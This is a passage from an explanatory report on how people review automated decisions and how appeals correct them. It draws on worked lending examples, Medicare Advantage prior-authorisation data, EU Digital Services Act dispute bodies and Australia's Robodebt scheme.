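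Reviewers need authority they can use in practice. In one of the Dutch examples, software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. The EDPS wants job descriptions to state that reviewers may override a decision. It also wants reviewers to be able to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. A reviewer who notices the same coding error in 30 files can do more good by stopping the software than by correcting each decision.

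An organisation can easily promise reviewers enough **time** and later take it away. In the running example, 33 officers can give each of the 4,000 weekly refusals about 20 minutes. If the lender employs only three, they have less than two minutes per file. The EDPS recommends a maximum number of cases per shift, no other duties during reviews, and breaks after demanding decisions. The Dutch authority sets no minimum time, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. In Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, for example, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but their managers rewarded them for volume, and many notices went out without a proper check.

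Information from outside the system probably makes the most difference. The Dutch authority imagines a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags for clocking in late, and a reviewer who notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Such evidence helps the reviewer tell wrong decisions from right ones, so it raises h in the formula without raising f, whereas being more lenient towards everybody raises both.

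The authority adds that if reviewers have no room to consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated in law. It would let reviewers contact the person concerned, for instance about a blank address field. An algorithm might flag the blank as suspicious, but the person could have a protected address. Some people may find an official's questions intrusive or alarming, though the applicant who missed a payment while in hospital would welcome a call from the lender.

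A competent reviewer understands both the decision and the software. A loan officer may understand credit well but not know how often the model is wrong. The Dutch authority suggests that reviewers should know some basic statistics, the model's main inputs and its typical errors, or work in a team with someone who does. Even a well-trained team may be unable to understand some algorithms. Respondents to the consultation described certain ones as virtually impossible to follow.

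Training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced the system's failures during training became less biased, though the bias didn't disappear. These findings suggest that a lender should give new reviewers 20 real files that its model got wrong, as well as a lecture on automation bias.

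People also tend to stay close to the first piece of information they receive, so a reviewer who opens a file and sees "18: refuse" starts from the refusal. Both regulators suggest that reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's output, at least some of the time. The Dutch authority also advises against showing risk scores in red, because the colour can suggest that the person has already done something wrong. These changes take very little work, but having reviewers judge every file from scratch takes far more and uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save.

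### Checking the reviewers

The override rate is the simplest thing to measure, but regulators and scholars interpret it in opposite ways. Wagner worries when a person hardly ever disagrees with the system, while the EDPS worries when the system often needs correcting. Both can be right, because the correct number of overrides depends on the number of errors. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with the machine 95% of the time. Spanish police agreed with VioGén at that same rate, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the officers used their own judgment.

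An override rate also does not show whether the overrides were correct. Reviewer Y overturned 118 of the 4,000 refusals, and 80 of those refusals had been wrong. A reviewer who overturned 118 refusals at random would have the same override rate, but would correct only about six wrong refusals and overturn about 112 correct ones. The Dutch authority therefore treats the rate only as a starting point for further investigation.

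A better method is to plant cases with known answers. Airports do this with software that unpredictably inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends similar tests for reviewers. The Dutch authority calls them mystery shopping and also suggests adding the files of randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag, so that reviewers can't assume every file is suspicious. A lender could plant wrong refusals to estimate h and right ones to estimate f.

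Testing reviewers with planted files would take a lot of files. If 5% of the machine's refusals are wrong and reviewers correct 40% of those (h), review is useful when they overturn 1% of the right refusals (f) and harmful when they overturn 3%. In a test with 100 planted right refusals, a reviewer whose true f is 3% would overturn at most one about one time in five, and so look safe. Reliable figures would take closer to 1,000 files, which is feasible for a large lender that pools its reviewers' results but not for a small one. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make h look too high.

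Results should go back to the reviewers as well as to their managers. Based on the experiment with 1,411 professionals, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm, as it did in Poland. A lender can reduce that risk by monitoring upheld refusals as closely as overturned ones. The EDPS's checklist suggests auditing a sample of perhaps 10% of decisions, with a mixture of outcomes.

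For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS wants at least two people to check each one independently. How much this helps depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two reviewers as good as X look at every refusal, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Wrong refusals corrected | New wrong approvals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 80 | 114 | 5.85% |
| Overturn if both agree | 32 | 3 | 4.3% |
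| Overturn if either wants to | 128 | 225 | 7.4% |

Requiring the two reviewers to agree improves decisions, even though each reviewer alone makes them worse, but it leaves 48 wrongly refused applicants without the loan that X alone would have given them. The checklist calls for a formal way to resolve disagreements, such as passing the file to a senior colleague, who could spend more time on the few disputed files. In practice, the reviewers would make some of the same mistakes, especially if both had seen the same score first, so requiring agreement would help less.

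Many organisations may be unable to produce any of these figures. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, uses software to select people and businesses for closer examination. In its advice on such systems, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted automated selection without a special law if a person then meaningfully assesses the selected cases. According to a policy response from the Belastingdienst, the regulator later found that this did not always happen, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did. The regulator gave it until 1 December 2025 to send a plan for meeting the requirements.

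## What appeals correct and what they miss

Even perfect reviewers can correct only the wrong refusals that applicants appeal, so a lender can employ excellent reviewers and still leave most of its mistakes in place. An applicant whose record shows somebody else's missed payment may never learn of the entry, or may decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. If she appeals and wins, the lender may still fail to correct the record.

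### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

A wrongly refused applicant gets her loan through an appeal only if she passes five stages:

1. She learns of the refusal and suspects that it is wrong.
2. She appeals.
3. Somebody considers the substance of her appeal.
4. She wins.
5. The lender corrects the record and the decision.

If a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, the number of refusals it corrects is 1,000 multiplied by the rate at each of the five stages, provided each rate counts only the people who passed the stage before.

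| Stage | Share who pass | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the refusal and suspects a mistake | 80% | 800 |
| Appeals | 25% | 200 |
| Gets a hearing | 90% | 180 |
| Wins | 80% | 144 |
| Lender carries out the result | 75% | 108 |

The lender's process leaves 892 people without a loan, even though four of the five rates look respectable. The lender would correct 135 refusals if it trained its reviewers until they never upheld a wrong one, but 216 if it persuaded twice as many people to appeal. Clearer refusal letters that lead more people to appeal might therefore help more applicants than better reviewers would.

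### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best large-scale figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65, and about 33 million people received it in 2024 through private plans called Medicare Advantage. For many treatments, these plans require the insurer's approval in advance (prior authorisation). KFF, an American health policy organisation, gives rates for two of the five stages in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

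About 472,000 appeals led to about 381,000 reversals, which were 9.3% of all denials. Another 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed them. Unlike loan applicants, patients could have a doctor who knew the case appeal for them.

Not all of these denials were automated. Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but the figures don't show which. The health department's inspector general examined denials from 2019 in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Most refusals to pay for treatment that met the rules came from people overlooking something, such as a document, or from badly programmed systems. The figures are therefore better evidence of how appeals work in a system that makes millions of decisions than of how often machines are wrong.

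The 9.3% is also a share of all denials, many of which are correct. Nobody knows how many were wrong, because most were never examined. If all denials were wrong at the rate that insurers reversed appealed ones, about 3.3 million were wrong and appeals corrected only 11.5% of them. But the inspector general's reviewers checked a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials and estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that was still true in 2024, about 533,000 denials were wrong, and the 381,000 reversals could have corrected up to 71% of them.

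So the same appeals may have corrected a ninth of the mistakes or most of them. The low figure is probably an underestimate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The high figure assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake, so it is probably too high. Some denials may have been reversed because the doctor sent a document that was missing from the first request. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason for reversals. If an insurer upholds a denial, an independent body hears the case, and losing there harms the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to grant them.

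The rates also vary by treatment. KFF reports the inspector general's figures for patients who needed further care after a hospital stay. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
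| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

An insurer that loses 95% of its appeals was almost certainly wrong about some of the people who didn't appeal. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* draws the same conclusion about the nursing facilities, and traces half of the requests to one contractor, naviHealth. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Across the three types of care, an initial denial delayed treatment by an average of five to six days, a long time for someone recovering from a stroke.

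According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate the most important rate, the share of all denials that were reversed. The drop from the earlier 80.7% to 67% may not be a real decline, because the newer figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

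Two other American insurance markets, where no independent body automatically reviews denials that the insurer upholds, had reversal rates of 47% and 43%. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review makes insurers check their denials more carefully at the first appeal. If so, automatic review also helps patients whose cases never reach the independent body.

### Complaints against online platforms

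The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people two out-of-court ways to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. They can complain to the platform, and they can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which had reversed 30% of them. Courts could not have handled that many cases. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

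These bodies have grown quickly since. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It had the authority to consider about 12,400 of them. It judges platforms by their own rules. It made 10,285 decisions, in an average of 65 days, but platforms often failed to send it the disputed content.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
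|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which someone had reviewed the content. The 59% figure is a better measure of how often the platforms were wrong, though it also includes complaints about other people's posts. Where a platform had removed the user's own content, the centre overturned the decision in 52% of the cases it reviewed.

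People with suspended accounts did much worse. They sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests, of which over 5,000 were eligible, but it received enough material to review fewer than 150. It decided about a third of those for the user, so at most about 50 people won after a review of their case. People whose eligible disputes it couldn't review could get only a default decision, which gives the platform no reason to think the suspension was wrong.

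A platform can also ignore a decision against it, because these bodies' decisions aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from another body, User Rights. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in about 13%. Complainants eventually got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in less than 7% of those against Meta. Some of the article's contributors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, although the low figures for Meta do little to promote the service.

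Many users may not get as far as complaining. The campaign group HateAid (2025) tested the platforms' reporting and complaint channels for over a year and found serious deficiencies. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made promises by Meta legally binding, including simpler ways to challenge moderation decisions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20. Meta has four months to comply. These changes should make it easier to start a complaint, but they won't make Meta carry out more of the decisions it loses.

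### How appeals can widen inequality

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups. In group A, 30% of them appeal, and in group B 10% do, perhaps because fewer people in group B have time or know somebody who has appealed before. In both groups, 80% of appeals succeed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 100 |
| Appeal | 30 | 10 |
| Win | 24 | 8 |
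| Still wrongly refused | 76 | 92 |

Before the appeals, the lender treated the two groups equally badly. Now group B has 16 more wrongly refused people than group A. Appeals left nobody in group B worse off, so the gap is no reason to abolish them, but it does affect which reform to choose. If every justified appeal succeeded, 70 people in group A and 90 in group B would still be wrongly refused, so better reviewers would widen the gap from 16 to 20. Raising group B's appeal rate to 30% would close the gap. So would reviewing every refusal without waiting for an appeal, if the reviewers were equally good at spotting mistakes in both groups.

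Wrong decisions may also fall more heavily on one group before anyone appeals. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Some of that difference may have a medical explanation. But frail nursing home patients are also poorly placed to organise an appeal, and if they appeal less often, they would bear an even larger share of the errors that go uncorrected.

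The national figures can't show whether this happens, because they don't break appeals down by income, race or disability. A US rule from 2024 would have made Medicare Advantage insurers examine how prior authorisation affects people with certain social disadvantages. The Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the requirement, according to KFF.

Language can be a barrier too. Appeals Centre Europe considers content in most EU languages but offers its forms in only seven, which don't include Slovak. Yet Slovakia was among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per head. This may be partly because the Slovak association digiQ had submitted disputes about hate speech. An organisation that knows the procedure can use it on behalf of people who would never have filled in the form themselves.

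### Robodebt and the rule that survived its defeats

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income to calculate welfare debts, shows that a mistake can continue even after people win appeals against it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income couldn't by itself prove a debt, and he made several similar rulings that year. The department running the scheme didn't appeal, but it kept averaging incomes. According to the royal commission's 2023 report on the scheme, the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn that someone had already won. If the department had appealed, there would have been another hearing, and the tribunal normally published the results of those.

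A court case could have settled the question, but the department could prevent a judgment by conceding. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, it reduced her debt to zero, which left the court little to decide. In November 2019, in a case Deanna Amato had brought, the government finally conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no lawful basis. Six months later it promised to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts.

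The department's behaviour made financial sense, whatever its motives. If an agency sends 1,000 people a false bill for A$2,000 and 50 of them appeal and win, it gives up A$100,000 and may still collect A$1.9 million. Conceding to the 50 is much cheaper than allowing a ruling that applies to all 1,000. An appeal procedure that handles one person at a time can therefore settle the cases of those who complain most effectively and leave the rule in place for everyone else.

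Carney's rulings were correct. The problem was that the department treated each one as applying to only one person, and as long as it did, a tribunal full of equally good members would have produced the same result.

### Reaching the people who didn't appeal

**Publishing outcomes** is the cheapest remedy. Had the tribunal published Carney's rulings, a welfare adviser in another city could have copied the argument. Published statistics can also expose a bad rule, but only if they are detailed enough. KFF notes that an American insurer can report that 0% of appeals succeeded without revealing whether it rejected all of them or received none. The insurers also give a single figure for all treatments, which would hide a rule that wrongly blocks one kind of scan. In July 2026 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that it expects them to publish the underlying numbers, and it has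 proposed requiring them to do so.

Massachusetts required insurers in its private market to submit figures for each type of service. The state found that insurers received many authorisation requests for some services and approved nearly all of them. It then banned prior authorisation for many services, including radiology for patients with cancer. This helped patients who had never appealed but would otherwise have needed permission in future.

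A law can also require a decision-maker to **reopen similar cases** when an appeal reveals a shared mistake. Suppose a coding error wrongly ends benefits for 400 people. If they appeal and win at the Medicare Advantage rates, 37 get their money back. If the agency must look for everyone affected after the first successful appeal, all 400 can. The same duty would help if a lender had matched people to credit records by name alone, because the lender could search for every applicant with a doubtful match. It wouldn't help the applicant who missed a payment while in hospital unless the lender had recorded why other people missed theirs. Reopening can also reveal people who received too much, so the law would have to specify whether the agency may take money away from someone who never asked for a review, which many people would reasonably object to.

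**Collective complaints** let an organisation combine many cases, which spreads the effort and makes patterns visible. Three civil society groups took more than 1,000 disputes about hate speech to Appeals Centre Europe, which overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of them. But it decided each dispute separately and makes no general findings about a platform's policy. It knew of only a handful of cases in which the platforms had carried out the result. The body that hears collective complaints therefore also needs the power to order a change to the platform's rules.

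**Automatic suspension** can mean putting a decision on hold while someone challenges it, so that a welfare claimant keeps her payments until the hearing. This protects people from the effects of delay, but it doesn't help someone who was refused a loan, since there are no payments to continue. It can also do harm if a platform has to leave a scam online while a fraudster appeals.

Alternatively, a law could require the decision-maker to suspend the system if too many appeals succeed. Lawmakers in the US Congress have proposed a milder measure, penalizing insurers whose denials are overturned too often. But the decision-maker usually hears the first appeal, so an insurer that reverses 80% of appealed denials could avoid the penalty by upholding more of them, leaving patients worse off. An independent body would have to decide the appeals that count toward a penalty or suspension. Appealed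 cases also aren't typical, so a high reversal rate doesn't prove that the whole system is bad. A sensible law might use a high rate to trigger an audit of a random sample, like the inspector general's, and suspend the system if the sample confirmed the problem.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision feel fair

People may value the chance to appeal even if they never use it. Several experiments have tested whether having that chance makes an automated decision seem fairer, with conflicting results.

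Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about an imaginary loan application. They varied the stakes and whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations improved ratings of how fairly the lender had informed the applicant, and the chance to contest improved ratings of how fair the procedure was. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. They could have missed a small effect because they divided the participants among so many versions of the story, but they should have been able to detect a large one.

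That seems to conflict with *What's the Appeal?* (2022), in which Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues had people choose between imaginary review procedures that differed in who carried out the review, whether the affected person could take part, and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick answer. The studies' methods may explain the conflict. Someone comparing a human reviewer with a machine side by side will notice the difference, whereas someone reading about a single lender may not think about who does the review. Participants in the 2022 study also thought a fair procedure was one that gave them the best chance of winning, so their preference for humans may partly reflect a hope of leniency.

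In a large online experiment on social media moderation, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) compared several kinds of appeal with no appeal at all. None of the appeals made participants see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, many participants also questioned the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the consistency of the system as a whole, none of which an appeal about one post can settle.

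In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which participants considered a human judge fairer than an artificial one. The gap shrank when the artificial judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could understand, and in some comparisons participants considered the machine no less fair. The human judge's perceived fairness advantage was linked more to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than to distinctively human qualities. This gives little support to the idea that people want a judge who could one day be in their position.

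All four studies used imagined or low-stakes decisions, and someone who has lost a benefit may react differently. More importantly, a procedure can feel fair without correcting anything. A lender could send every applicant a friendly explanation and an invitation to appeal, then reject the appeals. Applicants might rate this process as fair until they compared results. A lender that corrected false records before refusing anyone, without telling applicants, would help them more but get no credit for it. These experiments can help a designer choose between procedures that correct equally many mistakes, but they don't measure how many mistakes each procedure corrects.

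### Building the appeal into the system

Many appeals fail because nobody thought about them until the system was in use, as with the platforms that couldn't find the posts behind their account suspensions. *Contestable AI by Design*, a framework by Alfrink and colleagues, tries to prevent this by making contestation part of development. It proposes five features for the system: safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways for people to influence a decision as the system makes it, explanations, a channel for requesting human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders examine the system. It adds six practices for the developers and the organisation, such as inviting disagreement during development, checking quality after launch and accepting third-party oversight.

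For the lender, this might mean showing the applicant her record before the software calculates a score, so that she can dispute the missed payment at once and perhaps avoid an appeal. If she notices it only afterwards, the refusal would link her to a reviewer who can correct it. A consumer group could use the tools provided for outsiders to check whether people with common names are refused more often.

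The framework combines earlier proposals, and there is little evidence that it works. In a later project, Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 civil servants in a large European city after showing them a film about an imaginary contestable camera car. The civil servants' concerns included who would represent the public and whether the city had the staff and skills to respond. If a city can't answer ordinary letters, it won't be able to answer challenges to an algorithm either, even if the form for submitting them is well designed.

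Landau and colleagues, whose proposals for American government agencies came from a January 2024 workshop, emphasize purchasing more. They want an agency to plan for challenges before it buys a system and to write the requirements into the contract, with advice from the people who will have to use the appeal and their representatives. This matters because an agency can't add a record of past decisions to software whose vendor never agreed to keep one. Small agencies may have too little bargaining power to insist on such terms, which is a reason for a government to set them for all agencies.

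### The price of free appeals

The most common objection to appeals is that they cost money and take time, and that free appeals attract complaints without merit. Eleven bodies now settle disputes under the DSA. None charges users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) call this arrangement the system's main flaw in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. They write from experience with an industry partnership whose member platforms would like to pay less, but they have some evidence.

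In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. When players could take a dispute to an outside body whose decisions were binding, the player in the platform's role decided more accurately. The result depended on the fees. Complainants paid a noticeable fee, and only when a complaint succeeded did the platform have to refund it and pay the body. The EU's final law made the decisions non-binding and allowed only a small optional fee for users. According to Sullivan and colleagues, competition then removed the fee, because users choose the body and hardly anybody chooses one that charges. Hungary's body charged about €10 until a regulation set the fee to zero in March 2026.

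Who pays for disputes affects how much a platform gains by deciding well. Suppose a platform faces 1,000 disputes at €100 each. Under the present system, it pays €100,000 whether it was wrong in 590 of them or in 100. Under the arrangement in the experiment, it would pay only for the disputes in which it was wrong, which is €59,000 in the first case and €10,000 in the second. Eder and colleagues point out that a platform that makes fewer mistakes will presumably face fewer disputes under either system, but the saving is less certain if people can complain for free about correct decisions.

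A refundable €10 fee costs a complainant with a 59% chance of winning about €4 on average, and one with a 5% chance €9.50, so it discourages weak complaints more than strong ones. But it also discourages people who can't spare €10 for two months or don't know how strong their case is, which would lower group B's appeal rate further. Charging the decision-maker more when it loses would preserve most of the incentive without charging the applicant. To keep the body from earning more by deciding against platforms, a regulator would need to collect the money and pay the body the same amount for every case.

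Delay is harder to remove, but much of it isn't inherent in appeals. At User Rights, platforms settled 35.8% of completed cases by correcting their own decision after reading the user's explanation, before anyone ruled on the dispute. One platform did this in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that the mechanism works but depends on cooperation between platforms and the dispute settlement bodies. It lists fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among the main problems.

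A lender could use the same approach. When an applicant sends a bank statement, an employee could check that one entry on the day it arrives and approve the loan if the corrected score is 22. Only the cases that need judgement, such as the payment missed during a hospital stay, would have to wait for a full review.
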